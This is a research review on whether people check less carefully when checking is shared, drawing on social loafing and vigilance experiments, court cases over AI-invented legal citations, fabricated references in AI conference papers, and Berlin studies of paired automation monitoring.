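Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News* reports that the participants had a financial incentive to tell true headlines from false ones. Because they were checking for their own benefit, the result is not ordinary social loafing.

People also seem to check less in company for a reason besides their beliefs about what others have checked. When the researchers made participants feel vigilant just before the task, those in company checked more, even though they had learned nothing new about whether someone else had checked. Jun suggested that company lowers people's guard almost by instinct, as it might for an animal in a herd. That would be a fourth reason for not checking, and people might not notice it in themselves. But vigilance could also make people trust the crowd less, so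 the experiment doesn't rule out that participants checked less because they believed others had looked.

No independent team seems to have published a repeat of these experiments, so the 35% figure is provisional. People may also have flagged fewer statements because they wanted stronger evidence before flagging one, while still being just as able to tell which statements deserved a flag.

### Lawyers who each relied on another

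Laboratory participants find it hard to explain why they didn't act, but lawyers who have filed invented citations have to explain it under oath. Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist, complete with plausible names and page numbers. In early 2025, two American courts dealt with cases in which several lawyers could have noticed such citations.

In Lacey v. State Farm, an insurance dispute in California, lawyers from two firms prepared a ten-page brief about whether the insurer could keep certain documents secret. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The order and sworn statements published by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) allow a reader to follow the brief from hand to hand:

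- A senior partner at Ellis George, busy preparing for a trial, used three AI research tools to put together an outline with citations. He emailed it to the other firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning the tools. He later said he had assumed that a thorough citation check had been completed. His firm added that he had expected the people drafting the brief to do it.
- An associate at K&L Gates wrote the draft. He had once worked at Ellis George and thought highly of its standards, so he took the citations in the outline to be "already cite checked".
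- A partner at K&L Gates read the draft and made broad comments. He presumed, without confirming it, that Ellis George would check the citations properly when it finalised and filed the brief.

The associate believed that someone had already checked, while his partner expected someone to do it later. The person who wrote the outline was relying on the drafters, who were relying on him. Both firms were competent and on good terms, which seems to have made things worse because each had good reason to trust the other.

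The associate's account is the most telling because he checked some of the citations. He looked up every case he had found himself and confirmed that it supported his point, but he did not do this for the cases in the outline. A belief that the outline had already been checked would produce this pattern, while laziness or lack of time would not obviously do so.

The K&L Gates partner made a similar assumption after the first warning. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, looked up several of the cases out of curiosity, found problems with two, and emailed the lawyers. They replaced those two and refiled the brief the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The partner said he had been confident that the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had identified, as if Wilner's few searches had been a full check.

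Wilner then ordered one of the two partners to personally check every citation and vouch for the result. Both partners and the associate did so, and they produced almost identical lists, including another case that appeared not to exist. They had compared notes, so the lists are not three independent results. Still, they were evidently able to do the check once a particular person was required to do it.

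None of the lawyers said that sharing the work had made him feel less to blame, but this is weak evidence that none of them felt that way, because people facing penalties have every reason to give a more respectable explanation. Their statements about the other two reasons also need some caution, since "I thought it had been checked" sounds better than "I didn't get round to it". Wilner did treat the blame as shared. He called the affair a "collective debacle", ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, and penalised no individual lawyer.

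In Wadsworth v. Walmart, three lawyers' electronic signatures appeared on a set of motions that cited nine cases, eight of them invented. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), one lawyer drafted the motions, uploaded them to his firm's own AI tool and asked it to add case law. He did not verify what it added. The other two, his supervisor and a local lawyer, apparently never received a copy before filing. They relied on his reputation and experience.

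Only the two co-signers were relying on a colleague to have checked. The drafter made a commission error by trusting the tool, and he can hardly have expected the others to catch his mistakes, since he apparently hadn't sent them the motions. As a result, none of the three lawyers who signed had checked the citations. The invented citations lacked page references and full dates, as the judge noted, so a reader could have become suspicious without searching for the cases.

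The judge held that a lawyer who signs a document has a duty to make a reasonable inquiry into the law it cites, and cannot delegate that duty to a colleague. He fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two lawyers $1,000 each. The rule makes every signer fully responsible, however many sign. It was already in force when the lawyers filed the motions without checking the cited law, which is a reason to doubt that a signature alone changes what people do.

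### References that several reviewers passed

Scientific papers have more potential checkers than most legal briefs. All the co-authors can read the reference list, and a conference then sends the paper to several reviewers. Even so, invented references have appeared in the proceedings of leading AI conferences.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three major conferences on language technology. Their software extracted about 740,000 references and searched databases for matching titles. They then looked up the suspicious references in 2,950 papers by hand. They found at least one reference to a non-existent work in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). They regard these as minimum figures because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

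About two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references among dozens of genuine ones. Sakai and colleagues think that only a reviewer who knows the cited work well is likely to notice these in the time available. They also point out that an invented reference doesn't prove that a language model wrote the paper. An author may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager that already contained the error, and so also assumed that someone else had checked it.

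Estimates of how many papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, contain invented citations differ widely. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted in 2025, or 1.1%. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found at least two citations that were likely invented in roughly one in twenty of that year's papers. They used different software and also counted references whose author lists were substantially wrong.

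Detection software can make much larger mistakes than this. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors? (2026)* reported a "phantom" rate of 17% in recent surveys of research on language models. A second audit, based on the surveys' source files, lowered the figure to about 0.14% of references, because most of the supposedly invented references had come from faulty extraction and classification. Counts in which people look up each suspicious reference, like that of Sakai and colleagues, are more trustworthy.

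Three to five reviewers read each of the NeurIPS papers, but nobody appears to have asked them whether they left the references to each other. In some fields, reviewers may not think of checking references as their job, in which case they have no responsibility to diffuse. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who infer that reviewers may see their job this way from the finding that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error.

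That defence is weaker for NeurIPS. In a statement quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research (2026)*, the conference said it had told its reviewers in 2025 to flag invented content. Several people therefore had the same instruction for each paper, yet invented references got through in at least 53 papers. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but so could a shortage of time or a belief that a bad reference matters little when the research is sound. The court cases are better evidence, because the lawyers had to say what they had assumed.

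Software makes it less important who checks. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of an automated scan at about four cents a paper, so organisers can check every reference themselves instead of hoping that a reviewer will. In 2026 the ACL, which runs one of the conferences that Sakai and colleagues studied, used an automated system to flag possible problems in the final versions of accepted papers. Senior organisers looked at each flagged problem and rejected more than 100 papers that cited non-existent work.

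### Why known failures give no failure rate

All of these examples came to light because an error slipped through, so they don't show how often shared checking works. Suppose colleagues check 1,000 legal briefs that each contain an invented citation and catch 990, so that ten reach a court. If they instead check 20 such briefs and catch ten, ten still reach a court. Shared checking worked 99% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, but newspapers would report ten failures in both.

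The ACL said in its statement that reviewers had already spotted many non-existent references at an earlier stage, and that the organisers had rejected those submissions. Those papers never appeared in any proceedings, so an audit of published papers would leave out the invented references that reviewers caught. Conference audits have a known total to divide by, the number of accepted papers, while counts of court cases do not. But that division gives the share of accepted papers that contain an invented reference, not the share of invented references that reviewers missed.

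These failures also lack a comparison group. Large firms usually put several lawyers on a brief, and conferences send every paper to several reviewers, so most failures will involve several people even if several people check better than one. To find out whether sharing a check makes it worse, researchers need to know where all the errors are and randomly assign people to look for them alone or with others.

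## Do people look less carefully for signals and errors when the search is shared?

People sometimes look less carefully when the search is shared, mainly when several people watch the same thing and nobody can tell who missed what. The evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which the experimenters planted the signals. Many of these tasks involve no automated aid, so trust in a machine can't explain the misses in them.

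### Four watchers and one quarter of a screen

In 1982 the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty asked people to watch for signals on a television screen divided into four quadrants. As Shepperd describes the experiment, half the participants believed that three others were watching the same quadrant, and the other half believed that they had a quadrant to themselves. Harkins and Petty told some people in each half that their responses were identifiable, and others that theirs were anonymous.

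People made more errors only when they were anonymous and shared their quadrant. They made few errors when their responses were identifiable, even with three others on the same quadrant, or when they were anonymous but had a quadrant to themselves. Everyone watched one quadrant, so the group that made more errors had no more work than the others.

Making each person's work identifiable seems to have been enough to prevent loafing here, but it was not enough in Kerr and Bruun's second experiment, where only the best or the worst member's result counted. A double check is closer to that experiment, because only one checker has to catch an error.

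Harkins and Petty also tested whether difficulty reduces loafing. They asked people to list uses for an object, either alone or as anonymous members of a group of nine. Some people had a knife, which has many uses, and others a detached doorknob, which has few. People in the group listed fewer uses for the knife than people working alone, but there was no such difference for the doorknob. Harkins and Petty had reasoned that people with a hard task would expect few others to come up with the same ideas, and would therefore feel needed. Alternatively, nearly everyone may run out of uses for a doorknob after a few, so even people who make little effort reach the limit. Shepperd found Harkins and Petty's argument against this explanation convincing.

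If the same reasoning applies to checking, people should look harder for subtle errors, which a partner would probably miss, than for glaring ones. But a checker rarely knows how subtle the next error will be.

Later experiments did not confirm the effects of difficulty or redundancy. Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues (1985), in *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure*, tested a panel of about 100 paid students on seven tasks for the US Office of Naval Research. Loafing appeared on only some tasks, and its size did not depend on how hard the task was or whether people thought their work was redundant. The average of 0.03 for unique contributions in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis is only weak evidence against these results, since it probably includes Harkins and Petty's own results.

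### When shared work competes with one's own

One of Barefoot and colleagues' seven tasks suggests a different condition for loafing. Pairs of students wore headphones and counted tones that came twice a second. Each tone played in the left ear, the right ear, or both at once, in which case it seemed to come from the middle. The students held up fingers to show how many tones they had heard.

On some trials, one student counted the middle tones and those on one side while the other student took off the headphones. On other trials, both students counted the same tones. Sharing the task did not make counting less accurate in this comparison. The average miscount was 0.43 tones for students counting alone and 0.32 for those counting together.

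The pattern reversed when each student had both a private job and a shared one. One student counted the left tones, the other counted the right tones, and both counted the middle ones. They made more errors on the shared tones than on their own. Barefoot and colleagues concluded that people with limited attention direct it to the work that is theirs alone. However, the shared tones on these trials were always the middle ones, which may have been harder to pick out.

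If the conclusion is right, sharing a check is most harmful when the checkers have other tasks. The operators in Berlin had their own sums and cooling valves to attend to as well as the shared controller. An inspector whose only job is to watch a conveyor belt has less reason to look away, even if a colleague is watching the same belt.

### Judging as one of several

Checking often requires a judgement about quality, as when an editor decides whether a summary is fair. *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985) reports two experiments, with 23 and 41 participants, in which people evaluated job descriptions. Some believed they alone were responsible for the task, and others believed they shared the responsibility. Those who shared it evaluated fewer jobs in the first experiment, and they put less thought into the ones they did evaluate.

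The researchers measured thought by fitting mathematical models to people's judgements. In a linear model, a person's rating of a job is a weighted sum of its features, such as pay and short hours. If a person looks only at pay, the other features get weights near zero. In the first experiment, people who shared the task used less complex strategies. In the second, sole judges used more of the available information, and a linear model predicted their ratings better, which suggests that they applied their standards more consistently from one job to the next.

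Counting completed evaluations would not have revealed this loss of care. Similarly, two reviewers can both sign off on every document after reading only the opening paragraphs.

People also put less effort into evaluating poems and editorials when they shared the job, according to Shepperd's summary of work by Petty, Harkins and colleagues. In experiments published in 1980, Petty, Harkins and Williams found that people who shared an evaluation judged good material more harshly and bad material more leniently than sole evaluators did. This is a serious fault in a checker, because someone who sees less difference between good and bad work can't correct for it by becoming stricter without also rejecting more good work.

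Shared judgement doesn't always suffer this way. Barefoot and colleagues found no clear loafing in either of their decision-making experiments. The job-description experiments were also small.

### A second person in the booth

Military researchers have long wanted to know whether two people keep a better watch than one. In a vigilance task, people spend a long time monitoring a display for rare, unpredictable signals. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments with inexperienced National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas.

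Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 small red lamps. The lamps lit up one after another, about four a second, so that a single light seemed to jump round the circle. When a lamp occasionally failed to light, the trainee had to press a button. Each watch usually lasted from one to two and a half hours.

In the first experiment, some trainees worked alone and others shared a booth in pairs. One set of pairs could talk about anything, including the signals, and the researchers scored each pair as a unit. These pairs kept detecting signals at a high rate for the full 90 minutes, while people working alone detected significantly fewer signals after the first half hour. Another set of pairs could talk about anything except the signals, and the researchers scored each member separately. Their detection rates declined over time and did not differ significantly from those of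 people working alone.

Two further experiments compared 20 trainees working in pairs with 20 working alone, at 24 signals an hour and then at six. Pairing made no significant difference to individual detection in either experiment, but partners' scores were similar, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.77. As far as the researchers could tell from the responses and from listening in, partners had not shared information about signals. Bergum and Lehr (1962) suggested in *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring*, a journal article about the same two experiments, that how much each pair talked might explain the similarity.

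Because partners were so similar, 20 paired trainees provided only about as much information as 12 unrelated ones, and the experiments could easily have failed to detect a moderate gain or loss. Similarity also makes a second person less effective as a backup. Suppose that in half of all pairs each person misses 10% of signals, and in the other half each misses 50%. If partners' misses are otherwise independent, both partners will miss 13% of signals on average. If people were instead paired at random, both would miss 9%.

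A visitor with authority had a clearer effect than a peer did. In another experiment, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant entered the booth about four times in 135 minutes, stayed until at least one signal had occurred, and pointed out any signals the trainee missed. Supervised trainees detected significantly more signals than unsupervised ones, and the officer's visits worked no better than the sergeant's. The visits also gave feedback and broke the monotony, so being judged may not have been the only cause of the improvement.

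Few of these arrangements encourage loafing in the strict sense. Partners who have their own buttons and scores are coacting, which means doing the same task side by side without pooling the results. Coacting shows the effect of other people's presence, which seems to do little harm to simple watching. Jun and colleagues found that the presence of others reduced fact-checking, but their participants could choose whether to check each headline, while the trainees had nothing to do except watch the lamps.

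### Does company help?

In more recent vigilance experiments, having a second person has mostly helped. In *Team Vigilance* (Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues, 2011), teams detected more targets than single operators in a simulated task of monitoring unmanned aircraft. In *The Independence And Interdependence Of Coacting Observers In Regard To Performance Efficiency* (Funke, Warm and colleagues, 2016), coacting groups also detected more than people working alone when they watched a video display for aircraft on collision courses. In both experiments, people felt less distress when they had company. Team members worked harder than lone operators in the 2011 experiment, but the 2016 experiment found no significant difference in workload.

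These results are good evidence for adding an observer to a watch, but weak evidence that each observer watches as carefully as before, because two people who each detect half the targets can still find three-quarters between them. *Team Size and Decision Rule in the Performance of Simulated Monitoring Teams* describes a fairer comparison, which uses made-up teams of two to five drawn at random from the records of individuals. If those individuals worked alone, they had no partner to rely on, so a made-up team shows how much extra observers add when nobody loafs. If a real team detects fewer signals than a made-up team of the same size, working together has made its members detect less.

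In *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*, Claypoole and Szalma (2018) had 100 people do a 24-minute monitoring task, without combining anyone's results. Participants worked either alone or beside someone who worked independently and was secretly helping the experimenters. Those with company had a lower proportion of false alarms and found the work less demanding, though no less stressful.

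Psychologists call such an improvement social facilitation. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes the classical theory, in which the presence of others strengthens whatever response comes most readily. This improves performance on simple or well-practised tasks, where that response is usually right, and worsens it when that response is wrong. One influential explanation is that people worry about how an observer will judge them, and a video camera can have much the same effect as a person.

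Deciding whether a court case supports the sentence that cites it is harder than a simple task like noticing a missing light, and the most natural response to a plausible citation is to accept it. So the presence of others may not improve checking that requires careful thought the way it improves performance on vigilance tasks.

### Looking less or reporting less

A person who reports fewer errors when others are also checking may be looking less closely, or may be looking just as closely but reporting only the clear cases. False alarms, which are correct items reported as errors, help to distinguish these explanations. In signal detection theory, the checker forms an impression of how wrong each item seems. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and wrong items seem worse on average than correct ones. The checker reports every item that seems worse than some cutoff, called the criterion.

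Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is a different quantity from the *d* that measures loafing. Researchers calculate it as

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. The cutoff, measured from the average correct item, is −*z*(false-alarm rate).

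Suppose that four people each receive the same 1,100 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Checker | Hits out of 100 | False alarms out of 1,000 | *d*′ | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks carefully at everything | 80 | 100 | 2.12 | 1.28 |
| Looks less closely | 60 | 100 | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| Looks carefully but wants more evidence | 60 | 31 | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Skips a quarter of the outputs | 60 | 75 | 1.69 | 1.44 |

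The last three all miss 40 wrong outputs, so they look the same if we count only hits. The person who wants more evidence can still tell good outputs from bad as well as ever, and would recover the lost hits if told to report doubtful cases. The person who looks less closely has lost sensitivity, so if they followed the same instruction until they reached 80 hits, they would raise about 244 false alarms instead of 100.

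Skipping outputs also reduces both hits and false alarms. The skipper in the table looks carefully at whatever they open, but the formula makes them seem less sensitive and somewhat stricter. Comparing the two reductions can help distinguish skipping from a stricter criterion. Skipping at random cuts both hits and false alarms by a quarter, while the stricter criterion cuts hits by a quarter and false alarms by more than two-thirds. A record of what each person opened is better evidence, which is why the count of cross-checks in the Berlin experiments is useful.

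To separate these explanations, an experiment has to report each person's hits and false alarms, both when working alone and when sharing the work. Bergum and Lehr measured correct detections and response times in their button-pressing experiments, so supervision may have made the trainees readier to press the button without making them more observant. Shepperd reports Harkins and Petty's result as a total number of errors, which doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Claypoole and Szalma found fewer false alarms, which might mean that people paid closer attention or that they were more cautious about responding. If hits also fell, the reduction in false alarms would not justify the extra misses in a safety check.

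The judgement experiments give better evidence that sharing a task can reduce sensitivity. People who shared the task used less of the information about a job, or saw less difference between a strong editorial and a weak one. Reluctance to complain would not alone explain these results.

A team also has its own criterion, which depends on how it combines its members' reports. In the simulated monitoring teams, counting any one member's response as the team's produced the most detections, and requiring every member to respond eliminated all the false alarms. The individual records were the same under both rules, so the rule alone can change a team's results. Two colleagues who report an error only when they agree on it will miss more than either would alone, even if both look as hard as they can.

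### When errors hardly ever come

At Bergum and Lehr's lower rate, only one lamp in 2,400 failed to light, which is rarer than many errors in automated output. But the lamps lit in such quick succession that a failure still came every ten minutes on average. At the same error rate, a person who checks 60 documents a day will encounter an average of one error every 40 working days, which leaves plenty of time to become complacent.

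People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which vision researchers call the prevalence effect. The effect of rarity on loafing is less clear. A checker who has found nothing for a month may be more willing to leave the next document to a partner. But a lone checker may already have slackened so much that having a partner makes little further difference. The experiments with frequent signals can't show which happens, and *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* is one of the few studies of double inspection with rare targets.

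Short sessions are a further limitation, because influences on attention can wear off quickly. In one of the Fort Bliss experiments, trainees earned 20 cents for each signal they detected and lost 20 cents for each one they missed. They did better than unpaid trainees only for the first 20 minutes of an hour's watch. When the payments stopped, they did worse than people who had never been paid. The benefit of company over 24 minutes could also fade in a longer session.

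Teams tire over time, as individuals do. In *Team Performance on Monitoring Tasks*, 20 teams of four worked through two three-hour sessions of a naval command simulation and showed the usual decline in sustained attention. *Social loafing under fatigue* describes an experiment in which male students worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep, either individually or as a group. Performance got worse over time, especially in the groups. In a second experiment, everyone worked in a group, and performance fell less when the experimenters made each member's results public than when they announced only the group's.

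Few checkers stay awake that long, but many work night shifts or still have documents to read at the end of a long day. If tiredness makes people loaf more, an experiment with rested volunteers will underestimate how much tired checkers loaf.

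## Do two people monitoring the same automation catch more failures than one?

Researchers have found a clear advantage for pairs only when each person expected feedback on their own work. Without that expectation, no experiment since 2000 has found that two people caught significantly more automation failures than one person alone. But some of these experiments were too small to rule out a useful gain, and the earliest recorded what a crew did but not who had looked at the instruments.

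### Two people in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the other 96 formed 48 two-person crews, according to *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report on this research for NASA.

Participants flew four simulated flights on a desktop computer. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. If nobody responded, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. An automated aid announced these events and gave the pilot instructions. The experimenters told participants that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always accurate.

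Each crew or lone student had six chances to make an omission error, when the aid failed to announce an event, and six chances to make a commission error, when it gave a wrong instruction. In the crews, both members were responsible for watching the display, but only the pilot could press the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

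On average, the students made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. These averages combine crews and individuals, because having a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error.

If a student working alone misses 31% of the unannounced events and a co-pilot independently misses the same share, a crew should miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six events. Given how much the scores varied, an experiment with 48 crews and 48 individuals would very probably have detected an improvement that large, but would more likely than not have failed to detect an improvement half that size.

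In Skitka's comparison, students who worked alone with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. A crew member who watched the display as if there were no aid would therefore have caught nearly all of them. When a crew missed one, both members had presumably been relying on the aid, each other, or both.

Loafing could explain why the second person didn't help, but so could the way the experimenters divided the work. The co-pilot was busy with arithmetic. A co-pilot who noticed a red gauge had to tell the pilot, who then had to respond before the ten seconds ran out. Even an alert co-pilot had less chance to prevent an error when the instructions were wrong, because the crew had made the error once the pilot pressed the button.

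The experimenters did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges, so they could not separate these explanations. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* therefore treats loafing in the aviation experiments as speculation.

Skitka's team also told some students before the flights that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and taught them about the two kinds of error that result. These students averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for students with the normal training, but they made no fewer omission errors. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the problem therefore reduced commission errors more than adding a second person or ordering students to check.

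### Professional pilots

Professional flight crews, who unlike student volunteers are trained to work together, also showed automation bias in a simulated aircraft cockpit (Mosier et al., 2001, *Aircrews and automation bias*). Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify made a difference. Performance on a control leg of the flight and the importance of the event best predicted how well the crews did.

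One of the events was a false message about an engine fire. In earlier research, lone pilots had wrongly remembered seeing other signs of the fire, an error the researchers called phantom memory. Crews made the same error, so having a second pilot who could see the same instruments evidently did not prevent it.

According to *Automation*, the pilot experiment had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so Mosier's team had to compare the crews with people in earlier experiments, who may have differed in other ways. Skitka's figures show how such comparisons can mislead. Students working alone with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events in one experiment, while the average in the crew experiment was 1.85. Having a partner made no significant difference in the crew experiment, so most of that gap probably came from something else, such as sessions that were half as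 long.

The experiment with pilots is therefore good evidence that professional crews still make these errors, but much weaker evidence that they make as many as a lone pilot would.

### Recording every check

Researchers in Berlin measured effort by making operators click to open each reading and logging every click. This method counts a reading as checked even if the operator looked at it without thinking about it, but an operator who never opened a reading cannot have checked it.

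Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey used this method in 2007. According to Cymek and colleagues' summary, people who believed they shared the monitoring made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and had a higher risk of omission errors.

In 2011, Marold varied what people heard about their imaginary partner. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a dissertation on the inspection of safety-critical parts, describes the results. People who knew only that they shared the task put in less effort than people working alone, and so did those who heard that their partner was motivated to do well. People who heard that their partner might slack off put in more effort to make up for it.

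This seems to conflict with Kerr's air-pumping experiment, in which people with a capable but idle partner pumped less. But Kerr's participants saw their partner slacking, while Marold's operators only received a warning and had a wall between them, so nothing they saw could make them feel exploited. The warning may also have suggested that the partner couldn't do the job, since Bertović describes it in one place as information about the partner's limited abilities and in another as information about possible loafing.

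Manzey and colleagues then tested a remedy in their 2013 experiment. They randomly assigned 46 people to three groups. One group worked alone, and the other two believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process. One of these two groups also heard that the experimenters would track each crew member's monitoring and give feedback afterwards.

People who shared the task without expecting feedback cross-checked significantly less than both other groups and were more likely to miss the automation's unexpected failures. Expecting feedback reduced both problems, but each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment doesn't show precisely how much it helped.

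Neither the 2007 nor the 2013 experiment could settle whether two people do better than one. Cymek and colleagues point out that the lone operators had scored close to the maximum (a ceiling effect). If one person already checks nearly everything, a pair can barely do better, even if both members work as hard as they can.

### The 2016 task, step by step

The 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues was the first in the series to compare a pair's combined checks with a lone operator's. Nearly all of the 36 participants were students. They practised each task separately, then did all three together for six minutes before the main session.

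A typical trial starts when a reaction chamber appears on the screen with the diagnosis "temperature high" and the planned action "reduction of temperature". The operator has five seconds to start checking. Clicking the temperature button reveals the real temperature and adds three seconds to the time allowed. Every diagnosis depends on two conditions, so the operator also has to open a second reading, which adds another three seconds. If both readings fit the diagnosis, the operator can leave the controller alone. If the temperature turns out to be normal, the operator clicks "manual" to take over the chamber. The next chamber appears two to five seconds after the last one disappears.

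The other two jobs continue in the meantime. Each sum stays on the screen for ten seconds. To drain and refill the cooling vessels, the operator has to open and close valves in a fixed order, which takes at least 14 to 38 seconds depending on the flow. Skipping a chamber therefore gives the operator more time for these two jobs, which nobody else will do.

A session had 144 trials, one about every 20 seconds. A full check required both readings, although one could sometimes expose a wrong diagnosis. Each pair's combined score was the number of trials that at least one member fully checked.

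| | Trials fully checked | Trials left without a full check |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 31.72 |
| One member of a pair | 84.56 | 59.44 |
| Both members of a pair combined | 125.00 | 19.00 |
| Two people who each check like a lone operator (calculated) | about 137 | about 7 |

The last row shows what a pair could achieve without loafing. If two people each skipped 22% of trials, as the lone operators did, and did so independently, they would both skip the same trial about 5% of the time. Judging by these averages, the real pairs achieved about half the gain possible from adding a second, equally careful person.

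### Did the pairs gain anything?

Pairs left about 19 trials without a full check, compared with about 32 for a single operator. This 40% reduction was not statistically significant (*p* = .18), so Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second operator. But in a real plant, a reduction that large could well justify a second operator.

The experiment was too small to show whether the reduction was real. Calculated from the published test, the 95% confidence interval for the pairs' gain runs from about 6 fewer trials covered to about 31 more, so adding a second person could make matters slightly worse or lead the pair to check almost everything. If pairs do cover 13 more trials, an experiment of this size would get a significant result only about one time in four.

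The published test may also overstate the sample size. Its degrees of freedom, which here should equal the number of independent scores minus two, are given as 34, which would require 36 scores. But 18 lone operators and nine pairs provide only 27 scores, which gives 25 degrees of freedom. The most likely explanation is that the analysis included each pair's score twice, once for each member. Counting each pair once would probably raise the *p*-value to between .2 and .3 and widen the interval. The average gain would stay the same, but there would be even less reason to treat it as zero.

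The evidence that members of pairs each checked less than lone operators did is stronger (*p* = .03), but the size of the difference is uncertain. The average gap was about 28 trials, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 53. The two earlier Berlin experiments found a difference in the same direction, which makes this one easier to believe.

Like Ringelmann's rope-pullers, the pairs fell short because of poor coordination as well as reduced effort. The two members together made an average of 169 full cross-checks, enough to cover all 144 trials, but they left 19 uncovered because they both checked about 44 of the others. If they had been able to talk, one could have taken the odd-numbered trials and the other the even-numbered ones. Each would then have needed only 72 checks, fewer than they actually made.

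Splitting the trials would have its own drawback, because no trial would get a second check. That matters little if opening both readings always reveals an error, as it should in this task, but it would matter a great deal with X-ray images, where a careful person can look right at a fault and miss it.

The pairs' advantage also shrank over time. They did better than lone operators in the first two of the 12 four-minute blocks, but then the lone operators improved and the advantage almost vanished, except in the ninth block. Cymek and colleagues saw this as a reason to worry about longer periods of shared work. The trend could continue over an eight-hour shift, but 48 minutes on an unfamiliar task is little evidence for that. The lone operators may have been getting faster at doing three jobs at once, which experienced staff would already have learned to do.

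People with a partner may have worked just as hard overall as people without one. They were solely responsible for the sums and the cooling system, and may have spent the time they saved on those tasks. The 2016 paper does not report performance on either task, though the researchers recorded it. Whether operators rest or do other work when they skip a check makes no difference to the safety of the controller, but it does affect the remedy. Someone who has moved effort to another job may need a lighter workload more than extra motivation.

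### What happened when the automation failed

In 2016 the researchers used a controller that never failed, so that people would learn to trust it as operators trust reliable systems in real plants. They therefore could not test whether someone who opened the readings would notice a wrong one.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) filled this gap with two experiments. Again, some people worked alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Those with a partner either learned that only the team's performance would count or expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

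The 25% drop in failures found occurred among pair members who expected no individual feedback. If a lone operator found 80 of 100 failures, a member of one of these pairs would find 60. Whether this loss cancels the benefit of adding a second person depends on how many failures a lone operator would find. In Cymek's experiments, pairs together performed no better than one person working alone.

People in pairs who expected individual feedback each checked about as much as lone operators and found about as many failures, and together they did better than one person. The experiments were evidently large enough to detect this advantage, so its absence in pairs without feedback is more convincing than it was in 2016. The experiments could still have missed a smaller gain in those pairs.

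The feedback was due only after the experiment, so nobody could use it to correct their monitoring during the task. Just expecting it changed how people worked. This suggests that people in the other pairs could have checked more, and that they hadn't misunderstood the task or run out of time. However, the people who expected feedback may have made time for the extra checks by neglecting their other work.

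Neither the 2013 nor the 2018 experiment seems to have included people who worked alone and expected feedback, which leaves some doubt about what the feedback did. The promise of feedback may remove loafing, or it may make everyone check more, including people working alone, and so hide a loss that still exists in pairs. In the second case, one person who expects feedback might do almost as well as two. To find out, an experiment would need to test people alone and in pairs, each with and without the promise of feedback.

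### What the operators thought they were doing

In 2016, Cymek and colleagues found that operators with a partner did not report significantly less motivation or liability than those working alone. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how well they thought they had performed.

The operators may have answered honestly. Someone who fully checks 85 of the 144 trials and expects a partner to cover many of the rest can reasonably believe that the team is doing its job. To them, skipping a chamber is a sensible division of labour, even though the partners never agreed on who would check what. Operators who think this way would not recognise themselves in an account of loafing as lost motivation. Telling them to try harder might achieve little, but showing them the 19 trials that neither partner checked might change their minds.

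This interpretation goes beyond the data, because the questionnaire did not ask people why they had skipped a chamber. They may also have wanted to look conscientious, or may have had no way of knowing how much a lone operator checks. With only 36 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

### From the laboratory to working teams

No published experiment appears to have logged cross-checks by professional operators monitoring the same automation in pairs. The Berlin experiments used mainly volunteers who had just learned the task, and the pilot simulation did not measure effort. Bertović says the automation experiments show loafing in "actual working groups", but also notes that their participants were students in simulations of industrial work.

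Professionals might loaf less because they are trained to check and would face the consequences of a missed fault, or more because they have watched the same system work correctly for years and know from experience that their colleague is competent. In Bertović's experiments on checks done one after another, people trained in materials testing, most of them trainees, did not show the loafing she had expected. But they were looking for defects in images, so the result may not apply to people who monitor a reliable controller.

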